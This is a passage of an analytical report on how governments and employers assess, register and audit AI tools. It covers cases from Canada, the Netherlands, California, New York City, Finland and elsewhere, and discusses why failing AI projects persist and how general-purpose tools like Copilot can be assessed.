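In Canada, departments publish their impact assessments, and the government keeps a public federal AI register. The register listed more than 400 systems in 42 institutions when it came out in late 2025, according to *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

Canada's directive requires an assessment only for systems that make or support administrative decisions, while the register covers AI more generally, including systems that departments no longer use. A department could have a dozen entries in the register and correctly publish no assessments, so dividing the number of published assessments by the number of registered systems does not give a compliance rate.

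A fairer test would select the entries that affect decisions about people and check whether each has an assessment. Links between register entries and assessments would make this easier, as the law professor Scassa suggested in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. Departments are supposed to publish their assessments on the government's open data portal, and Scassa noted that "some are" there. An entry without a link might be exempt from assessment, but the missing link would give readers a reason to ask.

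Nearly half of the published assessments concern systems at the immigration department, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Immigration officers decide a great many applications, so their department may have more systems that need assessing. It may also file assessments more reliably than other departments.

The Government of Canada built the first version of the register from existing records, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. The method is rough, and the government describes the result as an early version for gathering feedback. But searching existing records can reveal a tool that a department never thought to assess and might not declare if asked.

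The register and the published assessments are of little use for finding out whether an assessment changed a system. The register covers AI that is or has been in use, so it might omit a project that an assessment ended before launch. A published assessment describes the system as the department understood it when filling in the form.

Departments have to complete the questionnaire twice, so they could publish both versions with their dates. Readers could then see, for instance, that the benefits agency first planned to let its chatbot work out eligibility and later limited it to drafting letters. The second date would also show whether the agency finished the assessment before launch.

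After its fourth review of the directive, the Government of Canada added more detailed questions about systems and their effects and gave departments more space to explain their answers. This suggests that earlier answers had too little detail, which is consistent with the paragraphs that Employment and Social Development Canada pasted into its insurance assessment. The more detailed questions should make careless assessments easier to spot.

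It also matters who answers the assessment questions. IT departments often ran the early assessments, and people familiar with the process told World Privacy Forum that quality improves when lawyers and subject specialists take part. An IT specialist may know how a chatbot stores income records but not how long a claimant waits for an appeal.

### What Dutch auditors found

In 2024 the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organizations about the AI systems they used and those they had tried over the previous five years, and all 70 replied. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) counts 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were in trials, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

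For the 287 systems in use or on trial, the auditors asked whether the organization had documented an assessment of the risks.

| Risk assessment | Systems | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| Unknown | 74 | 26% |

The Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), reports that organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half their systems. That is a little too strong, because it counts the 74 systems whose assessment status was unknown as unassessed. If organizations had assessed all 74, the share with an assessment would be 72%. But an organization that doesn't know whether anyone assessed a system is unlikely to be acting on the findings.

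The 46% is not a rate of pre-deployment assessment either, because the question covered assessments made before or during use. The auditors also didn't check the assessments' content. Most were privacy assessments, and the others ranged from full human rights assessments to quick scans and included a business case. Even an excellent privacy assessment of the benefits agency's chatbot might not mention that 2% of its letters are wrong.

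Some organizations had deliberately put the assessment off. One said it didn't yet know how the AI would work or what data it would need, and would analyse the risks once a pilot had answered those questions. Several others planned to wait until they brought a system into regular use. People who want to try tools first would recommend waiting, but it is risky if the pilot uses live cases.

Other organizations had skipped the assessment because the system used only public information or no personal data. This is a weaker reason, because a chatbot that answers questions from published benefit rules can still give a claimant the wrong deadline.

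The organizations had classed 30 of the 287 systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and a third of the high-risk systems had no risk assessment. They classed 155 as minimal-risk, which brings no further duties under the Act, and 60 as limited-risk, which mainly requires them to tell people that they are using AI. The auditors thought these lighter duties gave organizations an incentive to choose a low category. Ewout Irrgang, the audit office's vice-president, wanted some form of oversight because the government was assessing its own risks.

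The auditors didn't show that any organization had chosen a category to avoid work. In their most striking example, three organizations put tools for comparing fingerprints in three different categories (minimal, limited and high). But the auditors pointed out that all three could be right if they use the tools for different things.

Organizations also didn't know whether their systems were meeting expectations in 35% of the cases where a system was in use, sometimes because nobody had set goals beforehand. Missing goals are what one would expect if an organization chose a tool before deciding what to use it for, though ordinary bad planning could have the same effect. Organizations said that 82 of the 141 systems they had ended performed as well as expected or better. One reason for ending a system was a lack of staff to develop it further.

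Very little of this was visible to the public. Only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were in the national algorithm register. Leaving out the other 411 was not always a breach, because organizations didn't have to list every system, and many were trials or had already ended.

The register then grew from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000 by September, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch interior ministry, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025). Those totals include local governments' entries and algorithms that aren't AI, so they can't be compared with the 433. Departments had promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. The state secretary decided against a legal duty to register for the time being, but asked the government's internal auditors to test whether the entries were accurate and complete. That test is more useful than another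 rise in the total, because a register can grow without including the most awkward systems.

### California's count goes from zero to six

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) requires the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that a state agency uses, develops, buys or proposes. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces a human decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as one about housing, jobs or health care. This is broader than OMB's "principal basis" test because the output only has to assist the decision. The list must also include the alternatives to each system and any research on whether it works. The law has no penalty for an agency that reports nothing.

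For the first inventory, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies responded and none reported a high-risk system.

Reporters found this hard to believe. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the corrections department gives most inmates a score for their risk of reoffending. In 2020, the employment department used fraud scores to pause unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people over the Christmas holidays, and about 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The corrections department's answer is harder to defend than the employment department's, which could have been true because the survey asked about the past year and the employment department wouldn't say whether it still used the tool.

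Jonathan Porat, California's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that he knew only what agencies reported. Even when his department could see a contract, it didn't know whether or how an agency was using the product. In a CalMatters guest commentary, *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson write that they asked for the data behind the inventory and received a spreadsheet with the word "no" for each agency.

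The second inventory, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), was quite different. Four of 182 agencies reported eight systems.

| Agency | System | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | COMPAS, which assesses inmates' needs | In use |
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | A score for the risk of a new felony arrest | In use |
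| Corrections and Rehabilitation | A tool that recommends responses to parole violations | In use |
| California State University | Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in exams | In use |
| California State University | Turnitin's detector of AI-written work | In use |
| Employment Development | Fraud scores for unemployment claims | In use |
| Cannabis Control | A checker for packaging that might appeal to children | In development |
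| California State University | A customized chatbot for reviewing job applications | Ended in October 2025 |

The increase mostly reflects better reporting. The corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The technology department explained that it had examined the answers more thoroughly and met with agencies to question them.

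Those checks were better at removing systems from the list than at finding missing ones. The department interviewed agencies that had declared a high-risk system, and six agencies then withdrew declarations covering seven systems. Most of the withdrawals look sensible. The withdrawn systems included a cybersecurity tool and a camera system with its AI features switched off. But the procedure did not include similar interviews with agencies that had answered "no", although any agency could add a system late. Copeland and Glaberson name two systems still missing from the list. One has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts risk among people in Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes.

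The entries do give outsiders enough detail to question how a system is used. For example, people with the highest reoffending score can't join the state's community re-entry programmes. The corrections department can't change an automated score, so anyone who disputes one has to appeal to the county that reported their criminal history. A legislator can question this arrangement now, as an assessor could have before the department began using the scores.

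Of the tools in the inventory, the packaging checker came closest to being assessed before deployment. The cannabis department uploads a picture of a product, and an OpenAI model flags packaging that might break the rule. Staff compared the model's answers with inspectors' on hundreds of images and found them "very comparable", though the inventory gives no error rate. The technology department also reviewed a risk assessment of the tool. The cannabis department's only research on this use was a look at the image-analysis products on the market, and it had considered no other automated system. It could still test the checker properly because the general-purpose model had a single task and inspectors could check its answers.

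The university's chatbot for job applications was the only system to end. One campus was developing it in spring 2025 to identify candidates who met the minimum qualifications. The inventory lists human review as the safeguard but gives no reason for ending the trial, so the decision can't be attributed to an assessment.

That chatbot shows how a general-purpose tool can be put to a high-risk use. KPBS noted that the inventory omits both the university's contract for a version of ChatGPT and Poppy, a state assistant that runs on models such as Anthropic's Claude. The omissions may be correct, because the law covers systems that produce a simplified output such as a score or a recommendation, and staff can use Poppy to draft documents and research policy. But they can also use it to build custom AI tools, and one of those could be another screener of job applicants. The state planned to start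 offering Poppy across its departments in July 2026, and under this law it would rely on each department to notice and report such a use.

Copeland and Glaberson object more broadly that lawmakers who pass a transparency law accept from the start that agencies may adopt these systems, and that building a bureaucracy around the systems then makes them a normal part of government. They are right that an agency can report a harmful system accurately and keep using it. Still, outsiders can now read how the corrections department handles appeals because of the second inventory, and a ban would also require someone to find the systems it covered.

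### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has gone further with companies by requiring independent audits and threatening fines. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An auditor must test the tool every year for bias by race and gender, and the employer must publish the results and post a notice with the job listing.

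For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These percentages don't measure compliance, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers the tools they use, and outsiders can't see which tools those are. If all 391 employers used a covered tool, the 18 that published audits are fewer than 5% of those required to do so, but if only 20 did, including those 18, the share is 90%. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no covered tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

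The law's wording makes it important that somebody can look inside the company. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors criticized the city's handling of complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. State auditors reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible breaches, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. Some of the 17 might turn out not to be breaches, and one company could account for several, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that the city was missing breaches that a more careful reviewer could find.

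Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A company that left a covered tool unaudited for a year could in theory owe at least $182,500, a serious sum for a small employer. But a company that thinks the city won't notice has little reason to pay an auditor, particularly if it suspects the results will be embarrassing.

The audit also tests only for race and gender bias. A tool that rejected good candidates at random could pass, though it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the candidates. An employer learns more about this one kind of harm from an audit than from a general form, but much less about other kinds.

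Local Law 144 provides little evidence about how companies treat general-purpose tools. An employer could commission a careful audit of its hiring software but give all its employees a chatbot that nobody had assessed. A manager might then use the chatbot to compare applicants.

A survey of companies would need to ask about particular tools, because many executives asked whether their company assesses AI risks would answer from its written policy. It could ask when staff first had access to a tool, when someone first assessed it for the work staff were doing with it, and whether the company restricted or refused anything as a result. The answers would need checking against purchase records and usage logs, for the same reason that California needed to check its agencies' answers.

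### Who decides, and who checks

The five systems of rules differ a good deal in what they require, but less in who makes the first decision.

| Rule | Who decides whether a system is covered | Who else checks | If nothing is filed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US high-impact AI | The agency | GAO and inspectors general, for some uses | The agency is supposed to stop the use, but OMB sets no penalty |
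| Canada's directive | The department | Outside experts, for systems at Level II or above | The public sees no assessment, though the register may list the system |
| Dutch algorithm register | The organization | The audit office ran a survey, and the government asked its internal auditors to test the entries | As of September 2025, there was no general legal duty to register |
| California's inventory | The agency | The technology department, mainly for systems that agencies declare | The law sets no penalty |
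| New York City's hiring law | The employer | The city, though state auditors called its enforcement ineffective | The city can fine an employer if it establishes a breach |

In each case, the organization that wants the tool is the first to decide whether the rule applies, so the US results don't look unusual. A US agency that avoids a label, a Dutch organization that chooses "minimal risk" and an employer that concludes the law doesn't cover its hiring software all save themselves work, but each could also be right.

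Penalties seem to matter less than whether anyone looks for undeclared systems. New York can impose daily fines, but it first has to discover that an employer uses a covered tool. California can't fine anyone, yet its count of declared systems rose from zero to six, with no change in the law, after reporters challenged the first inventory and officials asked more questions. The publicity and the questioning came in the same period, so it is hard to know which had more effect. The comparison with New York is even weaker evidence, because companies can keep their software private more easily than public agencies can.

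The easiest way to look for AI tools in use is probably through records kept for another purpose, as Canada did for its register. Invoices, contracts and answers to legislators exist whether or not an official has decided that a tool is risky. An auditor could use an invoice for 25 chatbot licences to decide which office to visit, although the invoice wouldn't show that the benefits agency's caseworkers were using the chatbot for letters about eligibility.

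## Whether an AI project can be stopped once it has started

The timing of a risk assessment matters less if an organization can give up an AI system it has already started using. An auditor who finds caseworkers using an unassessed chatbot can still assess it. If the agency is willing to switch the chatbot off after a bad result, a late assessment can still get it removed, although the delay wastes money and exposes some claimants to errors. If the agency isn't willing, only an assessment done before caseworkers began using the chatbot could have made a difference.

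### A benefits tool in Finland

In *AI innovation at the boundaries*, Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026) describe a project that continued despite repeated failures. They followed a team in a Finnish public organization for nearly a year and a half as it developed a generative AI tool for specialists who work on welfare benefit claims. In their conference abstract, *Boundary work and justification practices around GenAI in the Finnish public sector* (2024), they mention extensive observation and interviews, and say the project brought together an innovation team, service design consultants and others in the organization.

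Claims specialists have to find the right rule in guidance that is spread across many documents and keeps changing. University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration* calls this a widely recognised problem. The project's tool used a large language model to help specialists find the rule. The project therefore had a specific use and specific users, as advocates of defining uses first recommend, but it was still hard to stop.

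The tool's answers were inaccurate, imprecise and inconsistent, and it broke down repeatedly. Choroszewicz and Rannisto identified nine justifications that kept the project going despite these problems. Five were that the tool would make the work more efficient, save money, improve employees' well-being and make outcomes fairer for citizens, and that people wanted it. The other four defended the way the team worked, treating speed, bold initiative and experimentation as virtues and setbacks as normal. In their blog post *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (2026), the researchers add that the team often treated people's desire for the tool as a sign of its value.

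Efficiency, employee well-being and fairness were especially persuasive together, partly because they fit the ideals of a Nordic welfare state. But only a tool that works can deliver these benefits. If the tool gives a specialist the wrong rule, the specialist either has to look it up again or makes the wrong decision about someone's claim.

The team formed alliances with managers and consultants, and its meetings, reports and experiments attracted attention and resources. Its relations with the claims specialists were more competitive. The team asserted its authority over how the tool developed, while the specialists worked under stricter routines with less tolerance for risk. People who think incentives matter most would expect trouble, because the team wanted the project to continue and had a lot of influence over how people interpreted its failures.

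### How a failed test became a reason to continue

The team treated setbacks as expected steps in learning about a new technology. On this view, a bad test result is useful, and the natural response is to learn from it and test again. That can be sensible, but it provides no criterion for when to stop.

The team also shifted its attention from the tool's faults to its users and their organization. Choroszewicz and Rannisto report that the team increasingly treated making the tool work as a matter of training, prompting, document formats, workflows and general "AI readiness".

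Suppose the benefits agency tests a similar tool on 200 questions from old claims and needs at least 190 correct answers. The results below are invented.

| Test | Correct answers | The team's explanation | What it does next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 140 | Caseworkers wrote poor prompts | Runs a training course |
| Second | 146 | The guidance is badly formatted | Reformats the documents |
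| Third | 143 | The language model is out of date | Waits for a new one |

Each explanation could be true, and each leads to another test. After three rounds the tool is still about 47 answers short, and the small changes between rounds could easily be due to chance if each test used different questions. An outsider who saw only the second result might think the training had helped.

The Finnish team also struggled to work out why the tool failed, which made it hard to say what would be a decisive reason to stop. The team could reasonably hope that better language models would fix the problem, but Choroszewicz and Rannisto say this hope proved wrong several times. Models have improved a great deal since the fieldwork began, so a similar tool might do much better today. Even so, a team can say after any failure that the next model will be better. That is a good reason to test the next model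 when it arrives, but less of a reason to keep paying for the project until then.

The study covers one organization, and researchers can follow a project for a year and a half only if it lasts that long. A similar team that gave up after two months would have left much less to observe. The study also doesn't prove that the organization should have stopped. A failed test harms no claimants if specialists don't rely on the answers, though it uses time and money that could have gone into other work, such as reorganizing the guidance.

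### Staw's experiment on failing investments

An older explanation from psychology for why people keep going is escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action, particularly when they are personally responsible for choosing it. The best-known evidence is a 1976 experiment by the organizational researcher Barry Staw.

Participants imagined making investment decisions for a company with falling income. Some chose whether its consumer or industrial products would get an extra $10 million. Others read that someone else had made the choice. All then saw the next five years of results, in which either the chosen products had become profitable and the others had kept losing money, or the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the consumer and industrial products however they liked.

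Participants gave far more money to the failing products if they had made the first choice themselves. The company's prospects were the same either way, so a purely financial decision shouldn't have differed. One possible reason is that people want to justify their past decisions. They may also want to recover money they have already spent, or feel that bad news calls for action.

Staw's result has been hard to repeat. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), used his scenario with 365 Polish-speaking participants, about 50% more than in the original. They found no escalation, and participants invested more in whichever products looked more promising. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists this failure and a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of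 Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result.

Staw asked the participants who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, a step Białek and colleagues left out. Organizations often ask buyers for a written justification, so in this respect Staw's original experiment may be closer to a real AI purchase. If writing a justification makes people more attached to their choice, a form meant to make buyers think carefully could also make them slower to change their minds.

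The experiment is quite different from an AI purchase in other ways. Its participants saw clear profits and losses for both products, while an agency may have no good figures on whether an AI office assistant helps. Unclear results give a manager more room to defend a bad decision. But organizations have protections that the participants lacked, such as contracts that expire and new managers who didn't make the original choice.

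In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan used a working organization to test advice on managing escalation, because most earlier research had used students. They found conditional support for having someone other than the original decision-maker make later decisions. The benefits agency could apply this by asking a manager who had no part in buying the chatbot to decide whether to renew it. Changing the decision-maker might not have been enough in Finland, where the justifications had spread well beyond one person.

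### When it makes sense to carry on

Continuing with a disappointing tool can be sensible. Suppose the benefits agency's chatbot saves $15,000 of staff time a year. Licences cost $9,000 a year and training costs $16,000 once. Before the purchase, an assessor looking one year ahead would advise against it, because the agency would spend $25,000 to save $15,000. A year later, the agency has already paid for the training and would spend only $9,000 to save another $15,000, so the same assessor could reasonably recommend renewing the licences.

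A tool can therefore pass a late assessment when it would have failed an early one, even if everyone involved is honest and reasons well. The manager would be escalating if the tool saved only $5,000 a year and they renewed it anyway to avoid wasting the training.

If the chatbot's mistakes cost claimants $8,000 a year more than caseworkers' mistakes would, the total benefit to everyone before paying for licences is $7,000, which is less than the licences cost. The agency should then stop, even though it would still gain $6,000 in its own budget. An assessor who looks only at the agency's costs would miss this reason to stop, whether the assessment came early or late.

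### What ended 61 public systems

Many public bodies have paused or cancelled automated systems. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 such systems in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports, government documents and organizations' websites. They also studied 12 cases in more depth and interviewed 23 people. The data run to September 2020, before generative AI was common in offices.

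Public bodies cancelled 31 of the systems after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. Many of these covered facial recognition, which some of the police forces concerned may already have tried. Excluding those 18, 72% of the cancellations came after the system was in use.

Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that seemed to influence a decision, so one system can appear in several rows.

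| Factor | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |
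| Other | 5 |

The legal category combines ten legal challenges, eight of which succeeded, with nine city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing.

The study has no category for pre-deployment assessments, so it doesn't show how often they led to a cancellation. The closest category is critical government review, with 12 cases, but many of those reviews came from outside bodies such as inspectors general and privacy commissioners, sometimes when the system was already in use. Almost all of the 12 systems had also received critical media coverage, so some agencies may have cancelled because a review persuaded them and others because they were embarrassed.

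The German state of Baden-Württemberg offers the clearest example of a late assessment that helped to stop a project. It tested PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, for four years and involved a data protection officer from the start. It also asked for an independent outside review, which informed its decision not to continue. The case supports both those who want to try tools first and those who emphasize independent reviewers, although four years is a long trial.

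In Massachusetts, a commission examined the use of risk scores in bail decisions before the state had adopted any. It warned that defendants would struggle to challenge a proprietary system, and the warning influenced the state senate's decision not to introduce risk scores.

A review may achieve little if nobody has to act on it. Australia's automated debt system, known as Robodebt, sent people thousands of incorrect demands to repay benefits, and the government kept it for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. In Indiana, the contract was an obstacle. The state's automated benefits system had not worked as promised and thousands of people had lost food stamps or health cover, but the contractor expected the state to keep to the terms, which led to a long court case between them.

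### Campaigns against 40 algorithms

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 cases where the owner of a harmful algorithm had abandoned it or critics had called for the owner to do so. They searched research articles and three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts, and looked for additional cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documentation to reconstruct what happened. Owners had abandoned the algorithm in 24 cases and were still using it in the other 16.

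Most of the abandoned algorithms had already been in use, and owners gave up the majority without a court or new law forcing them to, though often after public pressure. Oregon's human services department, for example, spent four years working on a pilot of a tool for predicting child maltreatment, then dropped the tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Few owners explained their decisions publicly. Those that did often mentioned harm, which may be easier to admit once newspapers have reported it.

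Forcing an owner to stop a project took much longer, and could take several years when it depended on courts or regulators enforcing existing law. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to reach a settlement.

Johnson and colleagues also noticed that companies abandoned algorithms in consumer products relatively quickly, because users could see them and complain. Algorithms that organizations used to make decisions about other people lasted longer, since those people often didn't know about them. The benefits agency's chatbot would probably last longer too, because claimants can't easily tell that it wrote their letters.

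Stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to drop than systems that other work depended on. When a court ruled against an algorithm for allocating home care in Arkansas, officials had to scramble to create a new process. An AI office assistant could start as a simple chatbot but become much harder to remove once caseworkers stop maintaining their letter templates.

Some organizations that announced their plans for an algorithm early dropped it before it could do harm. After Missouri published its plans for a home care algorithm, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses completed assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how it would affect them. Outsiders can estimate a system's effects before deployment only if they know what it is for and get the details in time.

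Stopping late also leaves earlier decisions in place. In most cases where owners abandoned an algorithm after deployment, they didn't review the decisions it had already made. Rejected job applicants, for instance, were not reconsidered. Even if the benefits agency readily switched off its chatbot after a year, someone would still need to find and correct the faulty letters the 360 claimants had received.

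### Refusals that leave no record

These two studies probably miss many of the assessments that worked. If a reviewer rejects a tool before anyone uses it, there are no victims, lawsuits or incident reports, and usually no news story. In the study of seven US cities, for example, researchers learned of an IT leader's refusal to buy a product only because they interviewed her.

Suppose a government's assessors reject 40 tools before launch, and protests or lawsuits end another 10 after launch. Assessors then stopped 40 of the 50 cancelled tools, or 80%. Researchers who search newspapers and court records might find 8 of the 10 tools cancelled after launch but only 2 of the 40 rejected before it. In their data, assessors would have stopped 2 of 10 cancelled tools, or 20%.

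Researchers may also have found few rejections because assessors rarely reject anything. Neither study shows which explanation is right or how likely an organization is to stop a failing project. Redden and colleagues counted only systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. In the other study, 24 of 40 algorithms had been abandoned, but this isn't a 60% success rate for campaigns because the researchers chose well-documented cases. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one organization had dropped it. For example, police in Los Angeles stopped using the predictive policing product PredPol, but some other US police departments kept it, and the company that made it continued under a new name.

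Evaluators are less likely to miss projects that never reach regular use if they have a list made at the start. Denmark's national fund knew which 40 projects it had paid for, so its evaluators could count the 16 that finished without reaching regular use. Most of those 16 would probably not have made the news. The US inventories are less helpful because agencies withdrew several high-impact uses in 2026 without publishing what their assessments had found.

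Organizations could keep a similar list of requests for AI tools, starting each entry when an employee first asks for a tool. The entry would record the proposed use, the reviewer, the decision and the reason, and whether the employee later came back with a different proposal. Departments may be reluctant to publish their worst ideas, and vendors may object to having their products listed as rejected. Publishing a yearly count of refusals by reason instead, without product names, would avoid most of that embarrassment and still show whether assessors ever refuse anything.

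## Ways to assess a tool whose uses are not fixed

Publishing a count of refusals could encourage assessors to refuse too often, since refusing a general-purpose tool is easier than working out what staff will do with it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. Many agents never get past experiments because assessors won't authorize behaviour they can't describe or guarantee. Organizations usually get an agent approved by restricting what it can do until it fits an ordinary assessment, which suits narrow, procedural tasks but rules out many others.

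In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 10 of 35 developers of AI agents struggled to assess the risks of their products, partly because standard tests might not reflect real use. Reducing the risks often meant limiting the autonomy that made the product an agent.

Organizations that don't want to refuse a tool or guess its uses have four main options. They can assess the tool and its uses separately, approve classes of task, run pilots with a stopping rule, or rely on monitoring and human review.

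### Assess the tool once, then each consequential use

In a two-stage assessment, specialists examine a product's security and data handling before staff get access. An assessor then examines each use that could affect someone's money, rights or safety. Many organizations can share the first stage, because the product is much the same everywhere, but each has to do the second itself.

The Dutch government has taken this approach to Microsoft 365 Copilot. *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo from SLM Rijk, the office that manages the government's software suppliers, announced a central data protection assessment of the assistant. Microsoft's de Ranitz explains in *Microsoft Update* that the assessment was meant to help public bodies assess their own processing of personal data.

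The central assessment found four high risks. One was that incorrect personal data in a generated text could harm people economically or socially. According to Privacy-Web, SLM Rijk and IBD, the municipalities' information security service, advised against using Copilot until Microsoft had dealt with all four risks. IBD (2025) also warned that Copilot could access documents that an organization had not properly restricted.

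In September 2025, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* reported two medium and nine low risks in the paid education version. In May 2026, Microsoft's Kimmijser wrote in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that a reassessment had found the four high risks mitigated or reduced.

This is good evidence that a shared first stage can delay a tool and get a large vendor to improve it, which a single municipality probably couldn't do. But it doesn't show that public bodies then assessed their own uses.

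An organization can easily stop after the first stage. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, studied the statements that 101 government bodies had published about their AI. Many listed Copilot as a main use. Pan and colleagues point out that ordinary purchasing controls address the platform's risks, such as data security, but not the risks of the tasks that staff give it.

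Under the definitions published with *Appendix A* of the Australian government's AI policy, an agency can assess a tool such as Copilot in two ways. It can treat the tool as a single complex use and apply the safeguards that suit its riskiest task, or it can assess each use on its own, with a separate owner for each.

The first option is simpler and harder to evade, but it can take a lot of staff time. If a caseworker at the benefits agency needs three minutes to check a text, checking 5,000 letters a month takes 250 hours. Checking the agency's 5,000 meeting notes just as carefully would take another 250 hours, even though those notes normally never reach a claimant.

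Assessing the letters separately might take 40 hours. If the assessment led the agency to halve the chatbot's error rate, 15 fewer faulty letters would go out each month, or 180 a year. That is about 13 minutes of assessment for each faulty letter avoided in the first year, which seems well worth it. Spending the same 40 hours assessing meeting agendas would prevent very little harm.

### Approve classes of task

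An organization can also list the kinds of tasks that staff may and may not do with a tool, and require a new review when a use changes. In a version of this, the US personnel agency's hiring memo sorts hiring tasks into those that are generally high-impact and those that aren't.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) plans more detailed guidance for its chat tools. In response to its Office of Inspector General, the VA agreed in principle to define which clinical uses are permissible. The guidance is supposed to set out the performance tests, impact assessments and other steps required before staff use a tool for a specified purpose, along with technical controls and penalties for inappropriate use.

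The guidance is due in April 2027, 15 months after the inspectors first warned of a risk to patients. Staff already use the tools heavily, and one internal forum about VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days. A VA leader told the inspectors that the department was meant to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". A clear list would make this delegation more reasonable, because a clinician can more easily follow a rule against an unsafe task than assess a language model.

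A list also needs a trigger for review. In its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) tells agencies to revise their answers when data sources, functions or user groups change. In *Human-centred values*, another part of its guidance, the DTA asks what review and testing will apply if the scope of a use changes. Both are sensible because a tool can change as well as its uses. VA's chat tools couldn't search the web when the inspectors reviewed them, but VA later reported that web search was on in Copilot Chat. An approval based on the earlier version might no longer be sound, even if staff were doing the same tasks.

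Lists can fail in less visible ways. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, warns that AI inside an approved system can lead staff to rely on it in ways nobody has reviewed. AI can also combine scattered information, giving people access to more than the organization intended. If a list is very strict, staff may turn to public tools instead. The most common incidents in the study involved people uploading sensitive or internal material to such tools.

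### What each design would catch at the benefits agency

The benefits agency could adopt a two-stage rule that requires a second assessment whenever a manager proposes a use that affects claimants. Alternatively, it could list what staff may and may not do with the chatbot. The list would permit meeting notes, summaries, and letters written after a caseworker's decision, provided that staff check them, but would forbid using the chatbot to work out eligibility.

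| Use of the chatbot | Two-stage assessment | List of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing up a team meeting | Needs no second assessment | Permitted |
| Drafting 5,000 letters a month, as planned by the head of claims | Caught, so an assessor examines the errors, checking and appeals | Caught, and permitted only with checks |
| A caseworker pastes in a file and asks whether the claimant qualifies | Slips through, because no manager proposed it | Caught if the caseworker follows the list or an auditor sees the logs |
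| A caseworker decides a claim from a summary without reading the file | Slips through | Slips through, because summaries are permitted |
| A note of a case conference later helps to decide a claim | Slips through | Slips through, because the note was permitted when the caseworker made it |

The agency could use both the list and the two-stage rule. The list works better for a caseworker's spontaneous question because it applies to everyone who uses the chatbot. The two-stage rule works better for the letters because an assessor can examine how well the checks work instead of only requiring them.

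It could also improve the list by describing what staff do with the output. A rule such as "do not rely on a summary or note to decide a claim unless you have read the original" would cover the last two cases. Explaining it to 25 caseworkers for half an hour would take 12.5 hours of their time. The rule could prevent serious mistakes, but busy caseworkers may ignore it. As in federal hiring, reading the originals would also use up much of the time saved.

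### Can teams get better at foreseeing harm?

Both designs work better if the people writing the rules can imagine what might go wrong. Two experiments published in 2026 tested ways to help them do this.

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) held workshops with 28 people to design an AI assistant that could offer hints, group ideas and find relevant incidents. They then ran ten more workshops, five with the assistant and five without, with 54 other participants. Six of the ten were about a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, and four were about AI for allocating kidney transplants.

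Some teams used structured methods, such as asking what each consequence would lead to, while others brainstormed freely. Five raters with legal or AI engineering experience judged each idea's plausibility, likelihood, originality and other qualities.

| Ideas produced | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
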